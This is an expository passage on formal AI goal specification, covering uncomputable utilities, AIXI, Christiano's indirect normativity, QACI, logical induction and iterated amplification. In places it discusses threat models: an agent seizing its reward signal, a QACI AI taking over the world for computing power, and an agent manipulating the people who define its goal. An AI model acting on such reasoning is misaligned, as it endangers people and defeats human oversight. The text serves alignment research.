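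In the table, the probabilities follow from a simple formula. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, gave an example in which they don't in her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. Someone chooses a program at random by tossing a coin for each bit, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. The program runs for one step per round. If it halts, a machine presses the button in that round.

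This process is easy to simulate by tossing coins and running the program. We can compute the exact probability of a press within the first 1,000 rounds. But no program can compute the probability that a press will ever happen, a number known as Chaitin's constant and written Ω.

No program can compute Ω, because a program that did could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Any particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being chosen. If we knew Ω, we could run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that had halted, until the total was less than 1/1,024 below Ω. No 10-bit program still running at that point could ever halt, because its probability would push the total above Ω. The same method works for programs of any length, and for each length a close enough approximation to Ω is enough.

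Comparing options can also be as hard as computing their values. Suppose the robot can't touch the button, but can choose between a guaranteed utility of q and a utility of 1 if a press ever happens. It should take the guarantee if q is greater than Ω and refuse it if q is smaller. If a robot always chose correctly, we could compute Ω by offering it ½, then ¼ or ¾ depending on its answer, and continuing to halve the range. No program can compute Ω, so no program can make the right choice for every q. When q is below Ω, a program can eventually establish that it should refuse by finding a lower bound on Ω that is above q, but when q is above Ω, it could run forever without establishing that it should accept.

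Kosoy's example shows that an uncomputable utility function can still be a problem when an agent only evaluates propositions and its model of the world is computable. Some choices about the button remain easy, though. If the robot can press the button itself without giving anything up, it should do so even if it doesn't know Ω.

In standard probability theory, the probability of an eventual press must equal the sum of the probabilities of a first press in each round. Demski also drops this requirement, because an agent can't enforce it by checking finitely many beliefs. The robot could then use another number in place of Ω without violating his conditions, but it would make worse choices. If its estimate were 0.7 and Ω were 0.6, it would turn down a guaranteed 0.65 for a gamble worth only 0.6 on average.

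Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable case thoroughly first. She agrees that it's a mistake to define goals in terms of particles, but thinks a utility function can refer to ordinary things such as people. The agent could then learn the physics of these things without changing its goal. Demski wants to allow as many consistent preferences as possible so that the theory doesn't exclude any that humans have. For example, someone might think that no civilisation with a finite lifespan, however long, is nearly as good as one that lasts forever. This preference isn't continuous, so no program computes it, but it isn't obviously irrational.

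### When no policy is best

A second problem with discontinuous goals, which Kosoy also raises, is that there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The agent can press a button once for a reward. If it presses at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t, and if it never presses, it gets nothing. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5, and pressing at step 10 earns 0.9. Pressing one step later always earns more, but an agent that always waits for the next step never presses and gets the worst possible result.

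A best policy exists if the utility function is continuous and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the least upper bound over all policies. Infinitely many policies in that sequence must share the same first action. Infinitely many of those must also share the same response to each possible first observation. Repeating this argument for every later step defines a complete policy. Because the utility function is continuous, this policy's expected utility equals the least upper bound, so no policy does better.

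The same construction shows what goes wrong with the button. The values of the policies "press at step 10", "press at step 100", "press at step 1,000" and so on approach 1. But each policy waits longer than the one before it, so the policies converge to "never press", which is worth 0.

A best policy can exist without continuity. When the goal was only for someone to press the button eventually, pressing it at once was a best policy. When no best policy exists, an agent can still get close to the upper limit. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, pressing at step 100 comes within 0.01 of that limit, and pressing at step 1,000 comes within 0.001. The agent has to decide how large a gap to accept and wait only long enough to reach it.

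In his answer to Kosoy, Demski similarly proposes giving up on perfect choices and looking for a bound on how much an agent loses through its mistakes. This is harder when nobody knows the rewards in advance, because no test can reliably determine whether an agent that is still waiting will wait forever. An agent might expect each day to press the button the next day, without ever pressing it. Demski acknowledges that this could happen in his preferred approach, which uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims.

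Demski therefore thinks that the loss has to be judged subjectively. If a person's judgement of the agent's behaviour, or some idealised version of that judgement, is that it should press the button now, the agent is doing something wrong. Training could use this kind of feedback without waiting for an endless history to finish. But a judge who finds each delay reasonable could approve delays forever. Demski doesn't prove a bound on the loss, and he says he hasn't tested his intuition that allowing these goals will help researchers find better guarantees.

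### AIXI

The robot with the button had an easy choice, although no program could score its goal. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has a goal that is easy to score but a choice that is hard to compute. It receives a reward with every observation, and its objective is the discounted sum of these rewards, which is easy to calculate to any accuracy if the discount factors are known. The difficulty is in its beliefs, which cover an enormous class of environments, including every one that a program can simulate, and give more weight to simpler ones. AIXI uses these beliefs to choose the action with the highest expected total reward.

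Jan Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can follow AIXI's policy. If one could, another program could run an environment that simulates AIXI and gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. After the agent first acts differently, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI would never get these rewards, and it would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy.

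But this environment is among those that AIXI considers, and all its predictions have come true so far, so its weight never falls below its initial value, w. On a scale where 1 means the maximum reward at every step, doing something different must have an expected value of at least w. Once AIXI expects less than w from its own policy, it should do something different. This contradicts the assumption that its policy is best, so no such program exists.

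Leike and Hutter argue that a useful ideal should at least be *limit computable*, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when it has. AIXI as Hutter originally defined it can fail even this weaker test, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

Ties are one obstacle to computing AIXI's choices. If two actions are equally good, AIXI can choose either, but a program that keeps improving its estimates of their values can never confirm that the values are exactly equal. An agent that accepts a small loss ε doesn't need to confirm this.

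The other is that the original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another earns 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further rewards. Under the original definition, the agent takes the second action. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that this definition was a natural extension of the search used for games such as chess. Counting every reward the agent receives fixes the mistake and also makes the problem easier. Leike and Hutter show that, with this change, a version of AIXI within ε of the best possible value is limit computable.

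They also show that much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. Suppose an agent knows its environment, which never ends. If a program can compute the environment's probabilities and the discount factors, then a program can also compute a policy within ε of the best, because discounting lets the agent ignore rewards beyond a finite horizon.

### Goals without an upper limit

A computable goal can also be a problem for an agent that considers so many possible environments. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that a computable utility function always has a finite expected value for such an agent if and only if the function is bounded. That proof covers a single choice of input to an unknown function. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the problem to an agent that interacts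 with its environment repeatedly.

Suppose the agent's utility is the largest number it ever sees on a screen, and it gives the nth program on a list a probability of at least 2^−n. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs displays, ignoring programs whose numbers grow without limit. Like the busy beaver function, B eventually outgrows every computable function, including 2^n. So for infinitely many programs, the largest number displayed times the program's probability is at least 1. Each of these programs adds at least 1 to the expected utility, which therefore can't be finite.

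Experience doesn't solve this, because whatever the agent has seen, some possible environments fit all the evidence and will display a gigantic number tomorrow. Every policy therefore has an infinite or undefined expected utility, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

The simplest solution is to put an upper limit on utility. When each observation has only finitely many possible values, every computable utility function is already bounded, because a single horizon works for all histories and there are only finitely many histories of that length. The agent could also consider fewer environments, or care about something other than its observations.

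De Blanc mentions another solution, an *uncomputable* utility function. His example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's observations, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces them. This utility has no upper limit, but its expected value can still be finite. If the nth program has a probability proportional to 2^−n, the complexity of its output grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n, so complex outcomes are too unlikely to make the expected value infinite. The agent can therefore compare policies, which it could not do with an unbounded computable utility function.

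### AIXI with other goals

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's rewards with any continuous, non-negative utility function. This covers, for example, agents that seek surprising observations instead of rewards. They are partly motivated by safety, because an agent that maximises a reward signal might try to seize control of that signal. They prove that a best policy exists for every such utility function, though expected utility has to be defined carefully.

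Some environments AIXI considers are programs that may stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify all of them. A hypothesis might give the next observation a 40% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 1, leaving 20% unassigned. That 20% could represent the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could instead represent ignorance about what happens next. A cautious agent would then assume the worst possible continuation, a calculation called a *Choquet integral*.

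The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In one example, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a missing probability of ½ that no reward arrives and nothing more happens. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t, so always taking action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

If the missing probability means death, the reward of 2 at step t arrives with probability 2^−t, so always taking action 2 is worth

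2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔.

Action 1 is therefore better. If the missing probability means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. This adds ⅔ to the value of action 2, for a total of 4/3, which makes action 2 better. The two interpretations give the same values if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just like death.

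The cautious interpretation also has a computational advantage. If the utility function is continuous and a program can produce rising lower bounds on both that function and the agent's probabilities, then a program can also produce rising lower bounds on the best achievable expected utility. This isn't always possible when missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death. But an agent can't determine which action is better from lower bounds alone, because the lower of two bounds might still rise past the other. Wyeth and Hutter note that their result doesn't directly improve on the limit-computable version of AIXI.

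Their theorem doesn't cover "press the button eventually", because that goal isn't continuous. It does cover some goals that no program can compute, such as the earlier goal of saying whether each program on a list halts. That goal has a best policy, which is to give the right answer every time, but no program can follow it.

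## Can an agent pursue a goal defined by a calculation too long to run?

The tomato owner goes away for the summer and leaves the controller's objective in a sealed letter. The controller thinks there is a 70% chance that the objective is the heaviest harvest and a 30% chance that it is the best flavour. Heavy watering would score 1 for weight and 0 for flavour, and light watering would score the reverse, so their expected scores are 0.7 and 0.3. Moderate watering would score 0.8 either way, which is better than both. If the controller can open the letter for a deduction of 0.05, it can water according to the actual objective and score 0.95.

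The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses an envelope to explain how an AI could pursue values that nobody has written into its program. A reader's 2020 summary of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* quotes the AI's final goal as "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope." The AI doesn't know what the envelope contains, but it can assign probabilities to hypotheses about its contents, based on people's other writing and their behavior.

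*Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for a reading group on the same book, describes the general rule. The agent has a probability for each possible world w, and for each world it has probabilities for the values v that might be the right ones there. The expected value of an action a is then

Σ P(w | a) Σ P(v | w) v(w),

where the first sum covers possible worlds and the second covers possible values.

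An agent that follows this rule gains nothing by forging the letter, because its goal is whatever the owner originally wrote. *Superintelligence 21* makes the same point about an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would want to hear the word as often as possible. An agent that instead treats the word as evidence about something else it cares about would only make that evidence less reliable by tricking the owner into saying it.

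The envelope is an *indirect specification*, a goal defined by reference to something that would determine it. Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity* when it is applied to human values. The designers specify a process for working out what is valuable, and the agent's goal is whatever that process would conclude. Unlike the goal in the envelope, the conclusion of a hypothetical process is not written down anywhere for the agent to read.

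### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a process of this kind a mathematical definition. It has three parts:

1. **A model of a person, H.** Researchers collect detailed data about a real person, such as brain scans. H is the simplest mathematical model that fits the data. The definition calls for a brute-force search through possible models, which nobody could carry out in practice.
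2. **An unlimited computer, T.** Nobody has to build T, so a mathematical description is enough, such as a Turing machine with an input tape. The definition connects H to T as if the person were sitting at a terminal. When H types a program, T returns the result, however many steps the program takes.
3. **A number, U.** H can use T to create a pleasant place to work and copies of the person to work with, and then spend centuries thinking about what is good. At the end, H enters a number between 0 and 1, which is the agent's utility.

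The definition amounts to a program that would print U if it ran long enough. U is therefore computable in principle but not in practice, like the number of primes below 2^(2^100).

H might type a program that never stops. T could cut off any program that would take more than, say, a million years, but H may eventually need longer calculations. Because of the halting problem, no rule can block every endless program while allowing every long one that finishes.

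U is a fixed number, and its definition doesn't take the agent's actions as an input, but U can still depend on them through what H does with T. Suppose H and the copies simulate universes until they find one that contains Earth and the agent. They watch the agent and enter 0.9 if it helps people and 0.1 if it harms them. The simulated agent runs the same program as the real one, so it makes the same choices. To maximise U, the real agent should therefore help people, because U is high if agents with its program do so. *Indirect decision theory* uses a simpler version that scores each possible world by how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

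Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the definition hides ethical choices in technical ones. For example, the modellers have to decide whether to include hunger in the model. Hunger makes people less charitable, but the capacity to feel it is part of what makes them care about the suffering of others. The modellers also have to decide how long H should think. If H ends up with slightly wrong values, an agent that maximises them may behave very differently from one that maximises the right ones.

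Other critics worry that H, with an unlimited computer, could spend centuries on entertainment, or that isolation could impair H's judgement. A community of copies might help, but its values could also drift. These objections all concern whether U would be a good goal, not whether an agent could pursue it.

### A question inserted into the past

Tamsin Leake, a researcher at the AI alignment organisation Orthogonal, proposed a definition that relies on a real person in familiar surroundings. She calls it QACI, short for *question-answer counterfactual intervals*.

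In QACI, a computer generates a file of random data, perhaps several gigabytes long, and a person reads it straight away. The person would spend about a week on any question in the file and save the answer in another file, but the file contains only noise. QACI's formula defines the answer the person would have written if the file had contained a question.

Leake and Persson set out the formula, which works roughly as follows:

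1. It considers every universe that a certain kind of program can simulate. Universes with simpler starting states count for more, and so do earlier moments, with the nth step weighted in proportion to 1/n². The trillionth step therefore has about 10^−24 of the weight of the first. If the weight halved at every step, our universe would count for practically nothing.
2. It looks for universes that contain certain identifying data, which might include a copy of Wikipedia. The designers save some of this data before they generate the random file and some afterwards, but all of it before they launch the AI.
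3. It finds the random file and swaps in a question of the same length. One program separates the file from the rest of the universe, and another puts the universe back together with the new file. The formula favours simple, fast programs that change little else.
4. It runs the altered universe forward and looks for an answer file with an agreed signature, a long code that is very unlikely to appear by chance. It prefers the match closest in time to the question, since a later one is more likely to be a forgery.
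5. It reads the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1.

The first question is a fixed request for a good way to score actions. A week is too short to answer it, so the person can return a formula that starts another interval, with this week's notes as the next question. This lets the person continue the work over a huge number of hypothetical weeks. Several lines of work can also run in parallel in case an accident spoils one.

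The formula can't be certain that it has found the right universe or the right files. Let h be a hypothesis about where they are, P(h) its weight, and s_h the scoring function that the person returns if h is true. In the simplest version, an action's score is the weighted average

S(a) = Σ P(h) s_h(a).

The AI chooses one action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then stops. Leake expects the action would usually be to build and launch a better AI.

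Leake hopes that random mistakes in locating the files will mostly cancel out, but worries about deliberate ones. Suppose 90% of the weight is on the right person, who gives action A a score of 0.90 and action B a score of 0.85. If the other 10% is on nonsense that favours neither action, A still wins. But if a hostile AI in the simulated universes has forged answers that give B a score of 1 and A a score of 0, A gets 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 and B gets 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.865. A small share of the weight can decide the outcome when the leading actions are close. The signatures and the preference for early answers are meant to prevent this, but Leake lists locating the files reliably among the problems that still need work. Another is that someone might launch a dangerous AI during one of the altered weeks.

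### Reasoning about the result

QACI's formula refers to whole universes, so people often object that no AI could calculate it. Leake replies that the AI only needs to make reasonable guesses. In her example, someone asks whether a man in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. Anyone could define this question using a simulation that runs from the Big Bang until it reaches this man. Running it is hopeless, but the people in the room can still make a good guess. An AI with no better method could ask them.

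Defenders of QACI add that a very capable AI will learn what people value anyway, as part of learning how the world works, so the formula only has to pick out those values. If it does, the AI can recognize that the calculation would lead to values it already understands, and pursue them without running the calculation. If the formula mistakenly picks out something else, a capable AI will work out what that is and pursue it instead.

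So the length of a calculation doesn't by itself prevent an agent from pursuing its result, just as an uncomputable utility doesn't necessarily prevent one from pressing a button. But guesses help only if the agent can feasibly obtain some evidence about the answer. Suppose an agent can choose between two payments. One pays, in dollars, the first digit of the number of primes below N = 2^(2^100), and the other pays the last digit. The approximation mentioned earlier, N divided by its natural logarithm, is accurate enough to give the first digit. Multiplying 2^100 by the base-10 logarithm of 2, using about 40 decimal places, gives a number whose fractional part is about 0.35896, so N begins with 2285. Dividing N by its natural logarithm gives a number that begins with 2600, so the first payment is exactly $2.

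Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the last digit. If all ten digits are equally likely, its expected value is

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) / 10 = 4.5.

The agent should therefore take the last digit, even though it can't work out what that digit is.

Now suppose that the two payments, in dollars, are digits of π, one 10^100 places after the decimal point and the other 10^101 places. Each payment is a fixed amount, and one could be $9 while the other is $0. But both have an expected value of $4.50, so the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer either. If somebody found a short proof that the first of these digits is odd, the expected value of that payment would rise to (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9)/5 = $5, and the agent should choose it.

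Christiano's U probably involves both kinds of question. An agent that knows something about people has good evidence that H would disapprove of torture. But it might have no useful evidence about which of two unfamiliar civilisations H would prefer after ten thousand years of philosophy. In that case, the agent could look for an option that H would find acceptable either way, like moderate watering, or leave both possibilities open.

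### Logical induction

Standard probability theory doesn't explain how to hold beliefs like these. An agent that follows it perfectly assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of the axioms it accepts, so it already knows every digit of π. A real agent hasn't worked out all the consequences of what it knows, and its uncertainty about the rest is called *logical uncertainty*.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a theory of logical uncertainty called *logical induction*. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. A theorem prover gradually adds to the list of proved claims. The traders are programs whose running time on day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

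The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose the market sells "the last digit is even" and "the last digit is odd" for 40 cents each. A trader can buy both for 80 cents, and one of them must pay a dollar. If the market kept offering prices like these, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the prices have to improve.

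Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion and proved that any method satisfying it has several useful properties. The method's probabilities converge, and in the limit they are consistent with each other. The method can also learn patterns before the theorem prover confirms them. Suppose a program can quickly generate a series of provable claims whose proofs are extremely long. A trader that buys the nth claim on day n would make unlimited profits if the prices stayed at 30 cents, so the probability of the nth claim on day n must approach 1. If a sequence of distant digits of π looks random to every trader of the allowed kind, the probability that the next digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

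These results show that a program can form sensible beliefs about calculations it hasn't run, but they only describe its beliefs in the long run. The program could set nonsensical prices for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit from finitely many mistakes. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the probability of a particular claim on a particular day. The published algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

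A better algorithm could be faster, but it couldn't let us calculate, for every claim, a day by which the claim's probability will be above ⅔ if it is provable and below ⅓ if it is disprovable. If it did, a program could run the market until that day and use the prices to separate the provable claims from the disprovable ones. For standard axioms of arithmetic, no program can do this for every claim.

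### Estimates without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, works on a more practical version of this problem. Its researchers want to estimate what a neural network will do by examining its structure, without relying on trial runs.

Trial runs are often a poor way to measure rare events. Suppose an AI does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. Tests on a million random inputs have about a 99.9% chance of missing it. But suppose the catastrophe requires three internal conditions, each of which holds on one input in a thousand. If the conditions are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives one in a billion, without anyone having to observe a catastrophe. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a thousand, and an estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of a million.

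In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed studying this style of reasoning, which starts by assuming that quantities are independent and then corrects the estimate as connections are discovered. Mathematicians already reason like this about primes. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, there would be about 6,250 pairs of primes two apart below a million. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, so the chance that both are odd is ½ instead of ¼, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither is divisible by 3 is ⅓ instead of 4/9, which multiplies the estimate by ¾. After similar corrections for all the larger primes, the estimate is about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169.

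Each correction requires only a short argument, and together the corrections bring the estimate within 1% of the answer without anyone listing the pairs. The arguments don't prove the estimate, because a connection that nobody has noticed could change it again. Christiano, Neyman and Xu left open whether a general algorithm could return a reasonable estimate for any calculation, given a set of such arguments.

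In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton at ARC tested methods for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models. The most accurate method searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely, then corrected its estimate for that search. It did better than extrapolating from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, and both did better than random sampling. But it still ran the model many times instead of estimating from the model's structure alone. ARC has since set a goal of finding methods that use a network's structure to make estimates at least as accurate as those from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

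Even if ARC succeeds, U would be a much harder case. Running a language model once takes little compute, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. U is the result of a single calculation that is too long to run even once. Its later steps also depend on what H decides in the earlier ones, so anyone estimating U would need some reason to expect that the details of those decisions don't matter much.

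### The same number behind a hash

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, argued that an agent's ability to reason about U depends on how the definition is written. A cryptographic *hash function* turns a file into a code that is easy to calculate from the file but very hard to reverse. Dai imagined replacing the brain data in Christiano's definition with its hash, and adding an instruction to search through all possible files to recover the original. If the hash is long enough that only the original matches it, H and U are the same as before. The extra search doesn't make the definition less precise, because the definition already included calculations that nobody could run.

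A real agent could learn much more from the brain data than from the hash. It might recognise parts of a brain in the data and begin to predict how the person would think. The hash is only a string of random-looking digits, and there are far too many possible files to try, so the agent can't work out from the formula with the hash that torturing people would lead to a low U.

People could still reach that conclusion because they know where the hash came from. Dai argues that we therefore can't assume an agent will be able to do all the reasoning about U that we can.

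Christiano replied that the agent could get its information the way people do. It could learn that researchers made the hash from a scan of a particular person's brain, then watch that person, ask other people's opinions, or borrow their ways of predicting human behaviour. The controller would likewise guess the contents of the envelope by studying its owner.

Dai doubted that an agent could do this before it had a usable model of a human being. He also wondered what it could ask people, since nobody knows how to formally define a word like "torture". That second doubt is weaker now that language models can discuss torture in ordinary English without a formal definition. But the agent must also treat its knowledge that people disapprove of torture as evidence about the output of a formula that contains only a hash, and no experiment with language models has shown that an agent would do this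 reliably.

The hash is an extreme case. An agent given the original data would at least have something to work with, so the objection doesn't prove that Christiano's definition is useless. But it does show that we can't judge from a goal's meaning alone whether it will guide an agent, because two formulas can define the same number and a reasoner with limited computing power may be able to use only one of them.

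### Working out the answer at any cost

When an agent can't easily guess the answer, it may have a strong incentive to calculate it. In the example with two distant digits of π, picking one at random earns $4.50 on average. An agent that knew both digits could pick the larger and earn $6.15 on average, so it should be willing to pay up to $1.65 to learn them. An agent that wants only to maximise U has no separate reason to limit the resources it uses for the calculation, and might turn every resource it can get into computers. It could then discover that it should have left those resources alone.

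The reply is that an agent able to take over the world could probably also predict that H would object to this. It could then keep people safe while it worked on the details, just as the controller can avoid overwatering before it has read the letter. But the reply relies on the agent having easily obtained evidence about U, and the hash objection casts doubt on that. An agent that could acquire computers but couldn't yet predict anything about H would not be restrained in this way.

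Leake accepts that QACI carries this danger. The AI's only goal is a high score for the action it chooses, and she writes that it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power if it could. The designers therefore have to isolate it so that it can affect the world only through the action it returns. She describes this as an unsolved part of the plan.

The agent might also influence the people who define its goal. Christiano's H is supposed to be able to simulate the agent, so the agent's behaviour can affect what H decides. The agent might, for example, behave so as to make H more likely to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. One suggestion is that H avoid simulating the agent until the hypothetical community has learned how to do so safely. This would reduce the risk at the start, but H can't ignore the agent forever, since U would then be the same whatever the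 agent did.

QACI protects against this better. Its formula takes no input from the AI, the first question is fixed in advance, and the person answers it in a week that ends before the launch. The AI therefore can't invent a manipulative question or pressure the real person to change the answer. The person in the formula could still simulate the AI while working on the answer, and would then face the same problem as H.

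### Predictions that should be easy

Christiano later conceded that it wasn't clear whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about his 2012 definition. He also worried that the definition relied on hypothetical people whose lives were very unlike ours and who might therefore reach different conclusions.

His revised definition uses questions that such an AI should find easier to answer. It starts with a person living in the real world today, whose AI keeps them safe. The person may not know how to evaluate the distant future, but they can choose someone better placed to do it, such as themselves after another day of thinking. That person can choose someone else, and so on. The last person in the chain evaluates the possible futures, and these evaluations define the agent's utility.

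The agent has to predict how fairly ordinary people would respond in fairly ordinary circumstances, and what would happen if it took various actions. It doesn't have to know what someone would conclude after unlimited calculation. Christiano expects an AI to be good at predicting people's responses, and an AI that couldn't predict the effects of its actions would have trouble gaining power. The definition is also meant to use the kinds of answers that researchers might learn to extract from an AI's knowledge. He doubts that those answers would include facts about huge mathematical calculations.

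Dai questioned whether these predictions would always be easy. The chain could lead to someone in a future that differs from anything the agent knows and that it considers very unlikely, so it would have had little reason to learn how people behave there. Christiano answered that he wants the people in the chain to be as similar as possible to those who will actually exist, and that the agent can reason about them in general terms without predicting everything they say.

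The chain has another weakness, which Christiano admits he doesn't know how to fix. The people in it are supposed to evaluate their own futures honestly, but someone near the end might realise that the AI made a serious mistake years earlier. If they report it, the AI has a reason to bring about a different future, in which the mistake never happens and the person who reported it might never exist. That person may therefore prefer to say that everything went well.

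## Can a target be learned from consistency conditions alone?

Suppose a solar pump waters the tomatoes every hour, forever, and earns a reward of 1 each hour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In most environments the learner has no such formula, because it doesn't know what will happen next, and it can't wait for infinitely many rewards. It can still find the total by using an equation that the right answer must satisfy.

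The *value* of a state s, written V(s), is the average discounted sum of all the rewards that follow it. This sum consists of the next reward r and everything after that, which is the value of the next state s′ discounted by one step:

V(s) = r + γV(s′).

This is the *Bellman equation*. If the next step is random, the right-hand side is an average over the possible outcomes. *Temporal-difference learning* starts with any estimates and keeps adjusting them to fit the equation. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state the agent has just left towards r + γV(s′), using its current estimate of V(s′).

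The pump is always in the same state. If its estimated value starts at 0, the first update gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The next gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and later updates give 2.71, 3.44 and so on towards the correct value, 10. Each update reduces the error by 10%, so after 66 updates the estimate is within 0.01 of 10. When rewards or next states are random, the learner moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new value, so that one lucky step doesn't change it too much.

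### One solution or many

The learner's target, r + γV(s′), is partly its own guess. To see why this still leads to the right answer, suppose two sets of estimates, V and W, both satisfy the equation in every state. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards:

V(s) − W(s) = 0.9 × [V(s′) − W(s′)].

Suppose V and W both satisfy the equation, and let D be the largest gap between them in any of the finitely many states. The equation implies that the gap in every state is at most 0.9 times D. Since D is itself one of these gaps, it must be zero. The equation therefore has only one solution, which must be the true values because they satisfy it.

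Without discounting, if every reward is zero, the true value of every state is 0. But the equation becomes V(s) = V(s′), which any constant satisfies, so a learner that starts with an estimate of 7 everywhere finds no error and keeps that estimate forever. The robot at the gate had the same problem. Its equation, x = p + (1 − p)x, has one solution if the button sometimes works, but becomes x = x if p is zero. A belief that someone will eventually press a never-pressed button can persist in the same way. The usual fix is a final state with a known value of zero. If the agent is sure to reach it eventually, the equation gives every earlier state a value of zero.

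Even with discounting, nearly consistent estimates can be far from right. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation is a poor measure of the error in the values. Suppose the pump alternates between two states that both have a true value of 10. If the learner estimates 15 for both, the two sides differ by only 15 − (1 + 0.9 × 15) = 0.5. If it estimates 11 and 9, they differ by 1.9, although each estimate is off by only 1 instead of 5.

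Fujimoto and colleagues also show that infinitely many wrong solutions can fit a finite dataset exactly. Suppose the data contain a single step, from state A to state B with a reward of 1. The estimates only have to satisfy V(A) = 1 + 0.9V(B). They do if both values are 10, but also if V(A) is 91 and V(B) is 100. The proof that there is only one solution applies only when the equation holds in every state, and the data contain no step that starts from B.

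### Iterated amplification

Prime counts also have to satisfy equations. For example, the debate judge checks that the counts for the two halves of a range add up to the count for the whole range. But a model that answers "zero" for every range satisfies all of these equations. To rule it out, we need a base case, such as the fact that the range containing only 2 contains one prime.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model on questions that are too hard for a person to answer or judge alone. The person, H, splits a question into smaller ones, asks copies of the model X to answer them, and combines the results. They call this combination of a person and several copies of the model Amplify(X). Training adjusts X to match it, so the consistency condition is

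X(Q) = Amplify(X)(Q) for every question Q.

The target is the answer the person would give with unlimited help from copies of the same process, each of which could ask for more help. Training doesn't require assembling all these copies, because each update uses only one level of help, just as a temporal-difference update uses only one step of an unending sequence.

At first X answers at random, but H can answer some easy questions without X's help, and X learns those answers. H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next. To save time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.

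One example is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Learning from results would mean waiting ten years for each design. A person, H, could instead ask about costs, risks and which passengers each design serves, and split those questions into smaller ones. Combining the answers requires value judgements, so X has to learn what counts as a good design from how H combines them, with no separate score to maximise.

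Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks with known answers, using a program in place of the person. In one task, a rule sends each of 64 items to another, and X must predict where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. For 20 applications, the program queries X for where the item goes after ten, then for where that second item goes after ten more. The base cases are single applications, for which the program gets the correct answer directly. If X had to supply those answers too, it could return every item unchanged, and every equation would hold.

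On all five tasks, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The program had to show how to split 6,000 to 24,000 questions into parts, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The researchers acknowledged that because these tasks were easy to split, the experiments don't show whether people could split real questions.

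Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a harder question needs several correct answers from the level below. Suppose X is right 99% of the time on the easiest questions and copies its target correctly 99% of the time, every harder question needs two correct answers from the level below, and errors are independent. Then X is right 0.99 × 0.99² ≈ 97% of the time at the next level and 53% of the time after five levels. Errors accumulate here, whereas discounting shrinks an error with every step. They may accumulate more slowly if X learns a pattern that lets it answer hard questions directly, or if H notices that some of the answers conflict. In the experiments, the program returned a question mark when answers conflicted.

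Splitting a question into smaller ones can also miss what the original question was meant to find out. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) connects amplification to later methods such as recursive summarisation, in which a model summarises the parts of a text and then summarises the summaries. It also reports that delegating parts of a task helped with factual questions and reading comprehension, but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, so answering them correctly wasn't enough.

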